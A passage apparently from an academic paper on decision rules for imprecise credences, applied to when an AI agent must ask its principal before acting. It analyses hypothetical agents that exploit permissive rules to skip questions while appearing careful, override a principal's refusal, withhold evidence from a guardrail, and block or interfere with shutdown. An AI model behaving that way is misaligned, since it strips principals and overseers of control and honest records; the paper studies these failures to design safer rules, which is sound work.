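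Elga considers three ways to forbid declining both A and B while still permitting the agent to decline either one. First, the agent's credences might narrow when it acts, so that declining A leaves it with an interval from 0.6 to 0.8 and it must then accept B. But this would mean that putting on a raincoat should make someone more confident of rain. Second, the agent might plan to accept B when it declines A. Third, we might judge the series of choices as a whole and call it irrational even though each step is permitted.

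Elga adapted the last idea partly from a principle that Brian Weatherson calls Caprice. One natural way to make it precise is to require that a single function in the credal set support the whole series. Declining A is best only if H's probability is at least 0.6, and declining B is best only if it is at most 0.4. No function meets both conditions, so the agent may decline either bet but not both.

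Elga raises the same objection to plans and to judging whole series. In one situation, Sally has just declined A and is now offered B. In another, she is only ever offered B. Accepting or declining B has the same financial consequences in both situations, Sally cares only about money, and her beliefs about rain are the same. Elga asks how she could be required to accept B in one situation and not in the other. If breaking a plan bothered her, she would have a reason to keep it, but by assumption it doesn't.

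Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong. An agent deciding about B can't go back and accept A, so it should make the best choice still open to it, and a standard for the completed series doesn't help it do that. This reply is convincing once A is no longer available, but less so beforehand, when the agent could foresee both bets.

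Sarah Moss compares the agent to someone facing a moral dilemma, who may reasonably act on one side of it and later come to favor the other. On her view, an agent with imprecise credences acts on the part of its credal set that it identifies with at the time. Declining both bets can then be reasonable if the agent has changed its mind about which part it identifies with, even though it learned nothing new about H. This defense doesn't cover an agent that drifts from one part to another without changing its mind.

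Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, points out that Elga can't simply appeal to dominance. Accepting both bets beats declining both in every state, but the agent never chooses between those two options. It chooses whether to take A, and later whether to take B. Chandler also shows that the rules for imprecise credences fare differently once we assume that the agent in Elga's example knows its own credal set, remembers what it did, and is certain that it will choose rationally later and that its opinion of H won't change.

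Under these conditions, an agent that follows Γ-maximin never declines both A and B. If it has accepted A, accepting B guarantees 5, while declining B has a worst case of −5, so it will accept B. If it has declined A, accepting B has a worst case of −7.5, so it will decline B and end up with 0. Looking ahead, the agent compares 5 with 0 and accepts A.

Maximality, E-admissibility and interval dominance still permit the agent to decline both A and B. Chandler proves this with a credal set of two functions, one giving H probability 0 and the other probability 1, and an agent that thinks it is 50% likely to accept B whether or not it accepts A. If H has probability 0, the expected value of accepting A is 10 and of declining it −5, so the agent should accept. But if H has probability 1, the expected value of accepting A is −2.5 and of declining it 7.5. This second function is enough to make declining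 permissible, though the printed proof names the other one by mistake.

Other writers have tried to replace the permissive rules. *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences* (Sud, 2013) describes an acceptable rule that gives the intuitive answer in Elga's case, and then a more elaborate series of choices that is harder to deal with. *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* (Susanna Rinard, 2015) treats imprecise credences like vague words. If the functions in the set disagree about whether an action is permissible, there is no definite answer. On this view, it may be indeterminate whether an agent is permitted to act without asking, so the agent would not have a clear permission.

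Suppose H is that the principal will travel next week. Bet A is a local engagement that the assistant could accept for her, and bet B is a discounted ticket. If she knows her plans and the assistant asks, it can take the right bet and get 15 whether or not she will travel. Acting without asking is worth at most 12.5 under any credence function in the set. So when she can answer clearly, both permissive rules avoid the problem by requiring the assistant to ask, unless asking reduces the payoff by at least 2.5.

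If she doesn't know her plans, the best reply is that the assistant should remember what it has already declined. A single assistant can do that easily, but she might have two, one handling engagements and the other travel. Each could decline its half of the pair for defensible reasons, and a rule about series of choices wouldn't help unless they told each other what they had done.

### Actions that can't be undone

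Later evidence is useful only if the agent can still act on it, and an irreversible action removes that opportunity. Permissive rules treat irreversible actions like any others, permitting them whenever at least one of the agent's credence functions favours them. An agent that follows such a rule may therefore lose its chance to find out that it was wrong.

Economists have studied a version of this problem since 1974, when Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. A planner can develop a natural area now or leave it alone. Development can't be undone, so leaving the area alone keeps both options open until more is known about the costs and benefits. Arrow and Fisher showed that a planner who replaces the uncertain benefits with their averages, and ignores the chance to learn more, will undervalue preservation. They called the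 missing amount quasi-option value, and it exists even if the planner isn't averse to risk.

Suppose an assistant can permanently delete an archive that its principal may no longer need. Deleting it now saves 10 if she doesn't need it and does 100 of harm if she does. In a month she will go through her files and know. Waiting until then reduces the possible saving from 10 to 8. If the probability that she doesn't need the archive is q, the main options are worth:

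deleting now: 10q − 100(1 − q) = 110q − 100

waiting, then doing as she says: 8q

waiting, then deleting anyway: 8q − 100(1 − q) = 108q − 100.

If q is 0.95, deleting now is worth 4.5, and waiting and then deleting whatever she says is worth 2.6. An assistant that ignored what it would learn from her answer would therefore delete now. But waiting and then doing as she says is worth 7.6. The difference between 7.6 and 2.6 is the quasi-option value, which is the expected harm her answer would prevent.

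Whether an agent with a credal set already counts this value depends mostly on which options it considers. Suppose q runs from 0.7 to 0.95. Waiting for her answer is then better than deleting now under every function in the set, by between 3.1 and 28.6, so both permissive rules require the assistant to wait, without an extra rule about irreversibility. But if the assistant only compares deleting now with keeping the archive for ever, which is worth 0, both rules permit deletion if any value in q's range is above 10/11, or about 0.91.

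The assistant might also expect her note to be so vague that it won't know what to do afterwards. Under Bradley and Steele's treatment of later choices, it then has to allow for the chance that it will misuse the note, so waiting no longer has a clear advantage. The assistant can also miss the value of waiting when the useful information is something it hasn't thought of. Arrow and Fisher's calculation includes only discoveries that someone can describe in advance, and in unfamiliar situations those may be a small part of what there is to learn.

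Another familiar problem is that the most confident function can make deletion permissible by itself. If q runs up to 0.99, deleting now is worth 8.9 at the top of the interval and waiting is worth 7.9. Both rules therefore permit deletion, although it is worth −23 at the bottom. The calculation counts the quasi-option value properly under each function, but it gives no extra weight to the fact that the mistake would be permanent.

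In Neth's examples, much more is at stake than an archive. An AI agent might use up a non-renewable resource, permanently change what people prefer, or cause human extinction. Changing people's preferences is particularly difficult because they might approve of the change afterwards. Their approval wouldn't be evidence that they would have agreed beforehand, so asking later can't make up for not asking first.

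The best argument against a rule forbidding every irreversible action is that waiting can be irreversible too. A cheap fare may disappear overnight, and a patient may get worse while the assistant waits for a doctor to call back. Anyone defending the rule would have to explain why letting an opportunity lapse doesn't count as an irreversible action. I think this is a good argument against a blanket ban, but it doesn't justify deleting things merely to save a month's storage.

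### Less knowledge, more permission

A permissive rule can let an agent act without asking when a better-informed agent would have to ask, though we usually expect the reverse. Troffaes points out that shrinking a credal set can only remove permitted options. Widening it can therefore only add them, because the functions that made an option permissible are still in the set. In the earlier example, where asking has a small downside, an agent whose credence in endorsement runs from 0.6 to 0.98 has to ask, while one with less evidence, whose credence runs from 0.5 to 0.995, may act at once.

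The philosophical literature on cluelessness covers the extreme case. Hilary Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016) distinguishes two kinds of ignorance about the distant effects of our actions. In simple cases, such as holding someone up for a minute, the act might change which children are born years later, but we have no more reason to expect a good result than a bad one, so these possibilities seem to cancel out. In more complex cases, we have serious reasons on both sides and can't tell how to weigh them.

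Andreas Mogensen applies maximality to such a case in *Maximal Cluelessness* (2020). Distributing bednets against malaria saves lives, but it may also affect population growth. That could affect natural resources, wild animals, technological innovation and perhaps the long-run future of civilisation. Some reasonable ways of weighing these effects favour giving to the Against Malaria Foundation, and others favour giving to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. If the credal set contains some probability functions that favour the first gift and some that favour the second, maximality permits either. Evidence that bednets save slightly more lives than we thought wouldn't change that, because the disputed long-run effects are so much larger.

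The same could happen when an agent decides whether to ask first. Imagine an AI agent that manages a bednet programme and could consult the trustees before changing its plans. Consulting them would delay the change by a month, and that delay would have long-run effects of the kind Mogensen describes. If the agent counts these effects, some of its credence functions will favour consulting the trustees and others won't, however good the ordinary reasons for doing so. The agent is therefore permitted to go ahead without asking, and it would have the same permission in almost any decision of similar importance.

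Some philosophers conclude that something must be wrong with imprecise credences. A related argument concludes that there is no impartial altruistic reason to prefer any action to any other. Someone who shared Elga's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum in July 2026 wrote that this argument didn't worry them because it relies on imprecise credences.

The problem may be the agent's goal rather than maximality. Maximality gives sensible guidance for ordinary aims, since walking into traffic doesn't come out best on any function in a reasonable credal set. It stops giving guidance when an agent tries to account for everything that will ever happen. An assistant that only has to work out what its principal would endorse doing with a folder can ignore the distant future. An agent that can't rank its options by their total effects may still have other reasons to prefer one, such as a duty to the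 trustees.

A defender of permissive rules can add that widening the set doesn't remove the option of asking either. These rules exclude options, so an agent with less information can exclude fewer of them, and it would be a mistake to treat "not excluded" as "authorised". This is right, but someone building an agent will want it to behave differently when it knows little, and neither permissive rule makes it do so.

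### Choosing among permissions for other reasons

An agent might choose among its permitted options by habit, by coin toss or from a motive. Suppose an agent wants to finish its tasks and would rather not be told no. If a permissive rule often lets it act without asking, this motive can determine when it asks. Each choice will comply with the rule, so nobody can find the motive by checking the choices one at a time.

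For example, an unendorsed action again does 100 units of harm, an endorsed one is worth 10, and asking reduces the payoff by 1. The agent's credence in endorsement runs from 0.9 to 0.995 on routine tasks and from 0.2 to 0.995 on doubtful ones. Both permissive rules allow the agent to ask or to act at once in either case, because the upper end is the same. The agent could therefore ask about the routine tasks and act at once on the doubtful ones.

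Suppose an assistant handles 100 routine tasks and 100 doubtful ones, and the principal would endorse 95 of the routine tasks and 50 of the doubtful ones. It asks only about the routine tasks, so her records show 100 questions and 95 approvals. To her, it looks like a careful assistant that rarely proposes anything unreasonable. But it has also done 50 things she would have refused, without breaking its decision rule.

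In a passage that Elga quotes, Isaac Levi denies that a rational agent must use the same probability function in two different decisions. On this view, an agent may be optimistic about its principal's wishes in one task and pessimistic in the next. Widening the set of probability functions makes things worse, because an agent that wants to skip a question needs only one function that favours skipping it, and it can look for reasons to include one.

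The permissive rule is part of the problem here, along with the motive. An agent with a single probability function and a bad motive can also misbehave, but it would have to break its rule or misreport its credences, and an auditor who knew the credences could detect either. The permissive rule still limits what a bad motive can do, because the agent can never choose an option when another is better under every function in its set. If its upper credence in endorsement were 0.98, it would have to ask about the doubtful tasks whatever it wanted. How much protection this gives depends on how narrow the credal set is and who decides what goes into it.

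We can learn something about such habits by testing present AI agents. An evaluator can give an agent tasks in which it isn't clear whether it has authority for some step, leave it an easy way to ask, and count how often it asks before acting. The test also needs matching tasks in which the authority is clear, or an agent that asked about everything would get a perfect score. Even if an agent asked in all 300 of 300 independent trials, a failure rate of about 1 per cent would still be within the usual 95 per cent confidence limit, and a 1 per cent rate gives a 99.3 per cent chance of at least one failure over 500 occasions. Such results also wouldn't test maximality, E-admissibility or any other rule for credal sets. When a rule permits both asking and acting, either behaviour complies with it, and to find a case in which it permits only one, the evaluator would have to know the agent's credal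 set. It isn't clear that present systems have one. As Neth notes, nothing in the transformer architecture, on which current language models are based, obviously corresponds to a decision rule of this kind.

### The dangers of requiring too much

A stricter rule isn't necessarily safer. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga concedes that, as Seidenfeld, Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich had argued, his two bets don't count against Γ-maximin. An agent that follows the rule and expects to go on following it will take both bets. But he also notes that the rule can require an agent to pay to avoid information. It therefore sometimes forbids asking, which is hardly an improvement on leaving it optional.

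A rule can also require too many questions. Suppose an agent had to ask whenever any function in its credal set gave some probability to a refusal. It would have to ask about nearly everything. At 500 actions a day and half a minute per question, its principal would spend more than four hours a day answering. She would surely start saying "yes" without reading, and the questions would no longer protect her. Her "no" might also become less informative, and an agent with little confidence in her answers may be permitted to override a refusal.

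Poor evidence doesn't supply the right probability function for an agent, which is the problem with giving it just one so that its decision rule settles nearly everything. Chandler describes a standard puzzle about someone who knows only the range of a quantity. They might spread their credence evenly over that range, but they know just as little about the quantity's reciprocal, and spreading their credence evenly over the reciprocal's range gives different probabilities.

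Suppose an assistant knows only that restoring some files would take between one and ten hours. If it spreads its credence evenly over the time, the probability that the job takes at most two hours is 1/9, or about 11 per cent. If it spreads its credence evenly over the speed, measured as the fraction of the job done per hour, the probability is 5/9, or about 56 per cent. An assistant that asks only when the job is more likely than not to take more than two hours would ask in the first case and go ahead in the second, even though it has the same evidence in both.

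Taking the midpoint of an interval has a similar fault. If the agent's credence in H runs from 0.1 to 0.8, it would value a ticket that pays $100 if H is true at exactly $45. Elga thinks that if the evidence is too thin to justify an exact credence, it is too thin to justify an exact price. In his errata he adds, crediting Moss, that an agent that uses midpoints may not bet like any agent with precise credences. For example, suppose exactly one of three outcomes will happen and the agent knows nothing about which, so its credence in each runs from 0 to 1, with a midpoint of one half. If it prices a $10 ticket on each outcome separately, it will pay up to $5 per ticket, or $15 for a set that will pay exactly $10.

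Elga argues only that a perfectly rational agent has a precise credence, and leaves open that several different ones might be reasonable on the same evidence. Two assistants with precise credences could then know the same things about their principal, with one required to ask her and the other required to act. Whoever chose each assistant's prior would already have exercised the freedom that permissive rules give an agent when it decides whether to ask.

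## Rules that turn the permission into a duty to ask

A permissive rule can be combined with a second rule that selects among the permitted options. Iskandar points out that without such a rule, maximality and E-admissibility don't even give evidence a single value. If the second rule required asking whenever a mistake would be serious, most of the dangers of permitting an agent not to ask would disappear. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers have proposed several candidates, though mostly to solve other problems.

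### Choosing the most secure option

Levi proposed E-admissibility in *On Indeterminate Probabilities* in 1974, but he didn't mean it to settle every choice alone. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, including Levi, describe his theory as lexicographic, meaning that it applies its tests in a fixed order. An option must first be E-admissible. A further test, such as security, then selects among the options that remain. An option's security is how well it does in the worst case, which we can measure by its lowest expected utility over the credal set.

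Because of this order, Levi's theory differs from Γ-maximin. For the old drafts, Γ-maximin requires slow storage. Levi's theory excludes storage at the first step, and deleting and keeping then tie on the security test. Yet storage would win against either deleting or keeping alone. This fits a point Levi emphasises in *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*, that we can't always evaluate a choice by comparing options two at a time.

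The security test works well in the costly-question example. There, an unendorsed action does 100 of harm, asking reduces the payoff by 1, and the agent's probability of endorsement runs from 0.6 to 0.995. Acting and asking are both E-admissible, but the worst case is 5 for asking and −34 for acting, so the agent must ask. It must still ask if bad news lowers the bottom of the interval to 0.2.

But below 0.1, asking has a negative expected value under some functions, because the answer will probably be "no" and asking is itself a burden. Stopping then becomes E-admissible too, and the security test selects it because its worst case is 0. As a result, an agent that knows almost nothing about its principal's wishes gives up without asking her. This is safe in most cases, but it makes the agent useless when a question would help most.

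The urn case is worse, because there the security test makes refusing evidence a duty, as Γ-maximin did. Under the test, the agent declines the bet whichever name it hears. An agent that predicts this finds that listening isn't best under any function, so E-admissibility excludes listening at the start, before the security test applies. This doesn't contradict Bradley and Steele's proof that Levi's rule always permits learning, because they consider the rule without a secondary test.

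A principal of unknown reliability causes the same problem. In the earlier example, her replies are right between 50 and 95 per cent of the time, and under the security test the agent stops if she says "no". Asking therefore means obeying her, which could be worth as little as 2, while acting at once is worth 4. Both options are E-admissible, so under the security test the agent must act at once. It must not ask, because it would obey her if she refused.

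Measuring security by the worst possible outcome, instead of the lowest expected utility, helps a little with the unreliable principal. Acting at once can end in an unendorsed action, worth −20, and so can asking her and obeying the answer, because she might mistakenly say "yes". The test therefore no longer forbids asking, but it doesn't require it either. The verdict on the urns stays the same.

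### Staying with the status quo

The economist Truman Bewley proposed a different addition in 1986, in a paper on choice when probabilities are unknown. Under his assumption of inertia, an agent leaves its status quo s for another option f only if f is better under every function in the credal set:

Eₚ(f) > Eₚ(s) for every p in P.

Bewley's subject was economic behaviour, such as people's reluctance to make trades they aren't sure about. But a designer could also make "ask first" an agent's status quo. In the costly-question example, acting is then allowed only if

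110p − 100 > 10p − 1, which means p > 0.99, for every p in P.

With inertia, an agent may act only if the lowest probability in its set is above 0.99, whereas without inertia one function at or above 0.99 was enough. An agent with an interval from 0.6 to 0.995 must therefore ask, while one with an interval from 0.992 to 0.999 must act, because asking is worse under every function in its set.

This rule treats asking as the status quo and requires it whenever at least one function in the agent's credal set favours it. Widening the set can add functions that favour asking but cannot remove any, so an agent that knows less has to ask at least as often, whereas under the permissive rule ignorance gave it more freedom to act. The rule also stops an agent with a bad motive from asking about routine tasks while acting at once on doubtful ones, because at least one function favours asking for each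 kind of task.

Suppose the agent asks about all 200 tasks in the earlier example. The questions subtract 200 from its score and the 145 tasks the principal endorses add 1,450, for a total of 1,250. The agent that asked only about the routine tasks would have scored −3,650, mostly because of the 50 unendorsed actions it took.

How often the agent must ask depends on how much harm its action could do. If an unendorsed action does harm L and each question imposes a burden c, the agent may act without asking only if its lowest probability that the principal would endorse the action is above 1 − c/L. With c = 1, the threshold is 0.8 for an easily reversed action that might do 5 units of harm. An agent whose interval runs from 0.85 to 0.995 could take that action without asking, but would have to ask before taking one that might do 100 units of harm. Lowering c raises the threshold, so the agent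 asks more questions. The value of c should therefore reflect the principal's declining attention, or the agent will assume she is as alert for its five-hundredth question of the day as she was for its first.

A more basic difficulty is that someone has to specify the status quo. Suppose an assistant has already begun clearing a folder, and its designer has made "carry on with the task" its status quo. The assistant now asks only if asking has higher expected utility than acting under every function in the credal set, which requires all the probabilities to be below 0.99. The top of the interval is 0.995, so under inertia the assistant carries on without asking, even though the credal set, the utilities and the rule are the same as before. An agent that could choose its own status quo would regain all the freedom that inertia removed.

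Doing nothing can also turn out badly. In Elga's example of two bets on rain, accepting both guarantees a gain of 5. If holding no bets is the status quo and the agent considers each bet separately, inertia requires it to decline both, because each has an expected loss under some probability function. Maximality alone permits the agent to miss the guaranteed gain, but inertia requires it to.

The urn case also needs a status quo for the choice after the agent hears the name. If the status quo is to decline the bet, the agent will foresee declining after either name and refuse to listen, even though listening was its initial status quo. If it is "do what I would have done without the evidence", the agent will bet after either name and has no reason to avoid hearing it. With the unreliable principal, though, the agent should stop by default after she says "no". Under the second status quo it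 would act, because stopping isn't better under every function.

Unlike an urn's name, a principal's "no" is a decision as well as evidence. A designer can make asking and then obeying the agent's status quo, and inertia will keep the agent there as long as at least one function assigns a high enough probability to her being right. But this doesn't protect her when every function favours acting despite her "no". If every function puts the probability that she is right at 60 per cent or less, acting is worth at least 1.8, and inertia lets the agent override her.

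### Committing to a plan

An agent that chooses among whole plans never accepts a loss to avoid free evidence, because it can plan to receive the evidence and then do what it would have done anyway. Choosing this way prevents the loss but doesn't create a duty to ask. In the costly-question example, acting at once is the best plan when the probability of endorsement is 0.995, so E-admissibility still permits it. Committing to a plan solves the problem of later indecision, which doesn't arise here because the agent will know exactly what to do once it has the answer.

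Applying the security test to whole plans does better than either remedy alone. The agent must ask the costly question. In the urn case, it may bet with or without listening first, and it won't pay anything to stay ignorant. With the unreliable principal, though, the most secure plans are to act at once or to ask her and ignore the answer, each worth 4, so the agent may ask but the answer won't change what it does.

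The agent also has to keep to the plan after its credences dilate. If it planned to bet whatever it heard, but applied the security test again after hearing the name, it would decline the bet. The combination therefore requires the agent to suspend the security test just when the worst case looks bad.

Bradley and Steele count only the acts available now as options, so on their account an agent can't simply choose a plan for its later self. It can set up something that will carry out the plan. For example, a software assistant could instruct a separate program to place the bet after either name, then remove its own access to that program. Starting the program is an act available now, so a sophisticated chooser can do it too.

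This kind of binding is dangerous when the plan concerns a principal's wishes. Iskandar defines a policy as a function that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make, so someone has to list those observations. An assistant that has bound itself to delete the drafts after "yes" and keep them after "no" has no instruction for "Didn't we archive those already?" If it treats every reply without the word "no" as approval, the principal has less control than if it had made no plan. She may also change her mind after answering but before the assistant deletes the drafts. A safe plan would have to leave room for new instructions, but each exception leaves the assistant with a later choice that the plan was supposed to settle.

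### Expecting the worst and calling a mentor

AI researchers have worked on agents that hand over control when they can't rule out a bad result. An early version appeared in Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Their agent has a mentor, who may be a human or a policy already known to be safe, and it decides roughly as follows:

1. It gives a probability to each of many models of the world and updates these probabilities by conditioning.
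2. It keeps the most probable models, until their combined probability reaches a level that the designer chose. A higher level keeps more models and makes the agent more pessimistic.
3. It looks for the policy with the highest expected reward in the worst of those models.
4. If it expects the mentor to do better than this worst case, it lets the mentor choose the next action.

This is deferring, since the mentor's choice settles what happens. Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never cause an unprecedented kind of event. They also prove that it eventually does at least about as well as the mentor, while the probability that it defers falls to zero. The agent therefore won't keep asking questions constantly, because it stops needing the mentor as it learns.

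The theorems assume that one of the agent's models is true and that its models include suitably bad consequences for unprecedented events. The agent is also an idealisation with unlimited computing power. And maximising a worst case doesn't solve the urn problem, because a pessimistic agent that predicted its own later choices would refuse to hear the name, just as it would under Γ-maximin.

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Cohen and colleagues apply the idea of guarding against plausible hypotheses to a separate guardrail, rather than to an agent that pursues rewards. They ask how the guardrail could bound the probability that a proposed action does harm when several hypotheses about the world are still plausible, and block the action if the bound is too high.

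Such a bound is possible because of a standard fact about conditioning. If the true hypothesis has prior probability π, then with probability at least 1 − δ its posterior never falls below δπ, however long the learning goes on. This holds because, if the data come from the true hypothesis, the inverse of its posterior never rises on average, and a positive quantity like that has a chance of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. A guardrail can therefore keep every hypothesis whose posterior is at least δπ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true hypothesis is always in that set, so the highest probability of harm under any hypothesis in the set is at least as high as the true one.

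Suppose a guardrail blocks an action and makes the agent ask the principal whenever the highest probability that she wouldn't endorse the action is above 0.01. If the probability that she would endorse it ranges from 0.6 to 0.995, the highest probability that she wouldn't is 0.4, so the agent must ask. It may act without asking only if the lowest probability of endorsement is at least 0.99. This is almost the same condition as under inertia, but the designer now chooses a limit instead of a status quo.

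Unlike inertia alone, the guardrail can relax as evidence arrives. Suppose the principal endorses either 60 per cent or 99.5 per cent of proposals for a kind of task, and each hypothesis starts with a probability of one half. The guardrail discards a hypothesis once its probability drops below 1 per cent. After nine approvals in a row, the less favourable hypothesis is still just above that level. The tenth takes it below, and the agent may then act on its own. If the less favourable hypothesis were true, the guardrail would have at most a 2 per cent chance of ever discarding it.

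That protection fails if neither hypothesis is true. A principal who endorses 90 per cent of such proposals has about a 35 per cent chance of approving the first ten. If she does, the agent will stop asking, even though she would refuse one proposal in ten. The protection therefore depends heavily on the assumption that one of the hypotheses is true, which is hard for an agent working in the open world to check.

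The method also needs a precise prior, which a credal set doesn't supply. The prior assigns each hypothesis a probability, and those probabilities determine which hypotheses are plausible enough to include in the set. Someone who adopted imprecise credences because no prior seemed justified will doubt this one too.

Dilation can also affect a guardrail. Suppose the guardrail blocks any bet that might have more than a 60 per cent chance of losing. Before the agent hears an urn's name, the chance of losing is exactly 50 per cent, so the guardrail allows the bet. After the agent hears either name, the chance could be as high as 100 per cent, so the guardrail blocks it. An agent that wants to bet then has a reason to keep the name from the guardrail. Designers could avoid this by having the guardrail assess the plan of betting whichever name the agent hears, which still has a 50 per cent chance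 of losing, or by preventing the agent from controlling the flow of evidence.

Later work has moved toward separate, cautious predictors. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict without pursuing goals and could serve as a guardrail for other systems. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it. A theorem about an ideal predictor may not hold for a trained neural network, because the network only approximates the probabilities that the theorem uses.

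### Ranking obedience above the task

All of these rules let a large enough benefit, or enough confidence on the agent's part, outweigh the principal's control. Benavoli and colleagues propose a rule for shutdown instructions that doesn't allow this. In their model, a human tells a robot either to shut down or to keep running. The robot can leave things as they are, block a shutdown or cause one. Under their rule, it should never block a shutdown the human ordered or cause one when she wanted it to keep running. They also assume that the robot's preferences about shutdown and its preferences about tasks don't depend on each other.

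Under that last assumption, the robot's utility is the sum of one number for shutdown and another for the task. They prove that the robot can meet both requirements only if the value of shutting down depends on what the human ordered. A designer might give the robot a bonus γ for obeying that is larger than the difference in utility between any two tasks.

A finite bonus for obeying a shutdown fails when the robot's remaining tasks are together worth more than the bonus. Suppose obeying is worth 100 and each task the robot could finish by staying on is worth 10. The robot obeys with nine tasks left but blocks the shutdown with eleven, because finishing them is worth 110. To set a large enough bonus, the designer would have to know in advance how much work the robot might have. An infinite bonus would make every obedient option worth infinity, so the robot would have no reason to prefer doing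 a task well to doing it badly.

Benavoli and colleagues therefore give the robot a list of two utilities, [obedience, task]. The robot compares options by obedience and considers the task only if they tie. It still tries to do its tasks well, but no finite amount of task utility can make up for disobeying, which makes its utility non-Archimedean.

They recommend building the top layer into the robot rather than having it learn that layer from examples of people's choices. If the examples leave out what the human had ordered, the robot will learn whichever preference is more common. A robot trained mainly on cases in which people wanted a shutdown would shut itself down when they wanted it to work. They leave implementing the whole system for future work.

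A duty to obey doesn't by itself require the agent to ask, and much depends on what the top layer contains. Suppose it contains the rule "take no action that the principal wouldn't endorse". Acting at once complies with probability p, while asking and obeying is certain to comply. In the costly-question example, p is below 1 under every probability function, so the agent may not act without asking, whatever the question costs. Stopping is also certain to comply, so the agent chooses between asking and stopping by their value for the task. If the question costs 1, asking is worth at least 5 and the agent must ask. If it costs 9, asking is worth −3 at the bottom of the interval, and the agent may stop instead.

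But if the credal set includes a function that is certain of endorsement, acting and asking tie in the top layer of the utility function under that credence function. The task then breaks the tie in favor of acting, because asking takes time or effort, and E-admissibility permits the agent to act. Ranking endorsement highest therefore doesn't ensure that the agent asks. Putting the act of asking in the top layer fixes this, because the agent can't persuade itself that it has asked when it hasn't.

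The drawback is that the agent must ask about everything the rule covers, however trivial. Benavoli and colleagues recognise a similar problem with the rule "do not kill". Driving always carries some risk of a fatal accident, so a robot that gave this rule strict priority could never drive out to fetch a coffee. They think a shutdown instruction is more manageable because it is clear and people can prepare for its effects. For example, an aeroplane's autopilot can safely switch off if there is a qualified pilot on board. A rule requiring an agent to ask would similarly need a short list of actions it covers and a safe way to wait when nobody answers.

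### When the agent has no preference

Lexical priority makes an agent want to obey. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) explains why it might seem attractive instead for the agent to have no preference about whether its shutdown button is pressed. He proves that, under certain conditions, an agent that prefers the button to remain unpressed will try to prevent people from pressing it, and one that prefers it to be pressed will try to make them press it. Further theorems suggest that agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have such preferences, and that patient agents will make sacrifices to act on them. An agent with no preference either way would seem to have no motive to interfere with the button.

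Thornley distinguishes indifference from a preferential gap, in which the agent doesn't weakly prefer either option to the other. Indifference differs from indecision in the same way for an agent with imprecise credences. A tiny benefit from staying on could lead an indifferent agent to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed, while an agent with a preferential gap may still have no preference.

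Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. Suppose such an agent will achieve a value of 10 if nobody presses its shutdown button and 4 if somebody does. The chance that somebody presses it is one half, but the agent can reduce that to one tenth by giving up 1 unit of value.

| Action | Result if the button stays unpressed | Result if somebody presses it | Ordinary expected utility |
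|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Interfere, at a cost of 1 | 9 | 3 | 8.4 |
| Interfere, at no cost | 10 | 4 | 9.4 |

An ordinary expected utility maximiser interferes with the button, but an agent with a preferential gap between running for longer and running for less time can't use the 10 to outweigh the 4. If it may choose any option that it doesn't disprefer, it is still permitted to interfere, even at some loss, because the gap leaves the two lotteries unranked. Thornley's theorem applies only when an agent has a preference, so it doesn't guarantee that an agent without one will leave the button alone.

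Another rule is needed, and one possibility is a dominance rule that compares results separately for each length of time. Interfering at a loss gives a worse result both when the button stays unpressed (9 instead of 10) and when somebody presses it (3 instead of 4), so the rule excludes it. Thornley's later proposal, in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), adds conditions under which the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length of time is, which also excludes interfering at a loss.

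Both additions still permit free interference, since the results are the same in each column. Plan-level choice had the same limit. It ruled out paying to avoid evidence but allowed the agent to avoid it for free. One answer is that resisting shutdown nearly always takes some effort or resources, so free interference should be rare. But the effort seems very small for an agent that can change a setting with one command. If leaving the button alone were the status quo, the agent would have an added reason to comply even when interference is free.

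An agent with no preference between hearing "yes" and hearing "no" has no motive to avoid its principal's verdict, so there is no danger that it will ask only when it expects approval. But it also has no motive to seek the verdict, and because asking usually has some downside, a dominance rule could even count against it. Lacking the preference makes a duty to ask easier for the agent to keep, but another rule has to impose that duty.

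The table compares the main rules in the three examples. The agent predicts its later choices unless the table mentions plans. The harm limit is 1 per cent, and a lost bet counts as a harm.

| Rule | Costly question | Unknown urns | Principal of unknown reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-admissibility alone | May ask or act | May listen, or pay up to 1.5 not to | May ask or act, and may override a "no" |
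| E-admissibility, then security | Must ask | Must refuse to listen, for any fee below 1 | Must act without asking |
| E-admissibility applied to plans | May ask or act | May listen or not, but never pays | May ask or act |
| E-admissibility, then security, applied to plans | Must ask | May listen or not, bets either way and never pays | May act at once, or ask and act anyway |
| Inertia, with asking and obeying as the status quo | Must ask | Listens if its default after the name is betting, refuses if it is declining | Must ask and obey |
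| Harm limit, with a question if the action exceeds it | Must ask | Must not bet, whether or not it listens | Must not act, even after a "yes" |
| Lexical priority for asking and obeying | Must ask, whatever the cost | Does not apply, since nobody gives an instruction | Must ask and obey |
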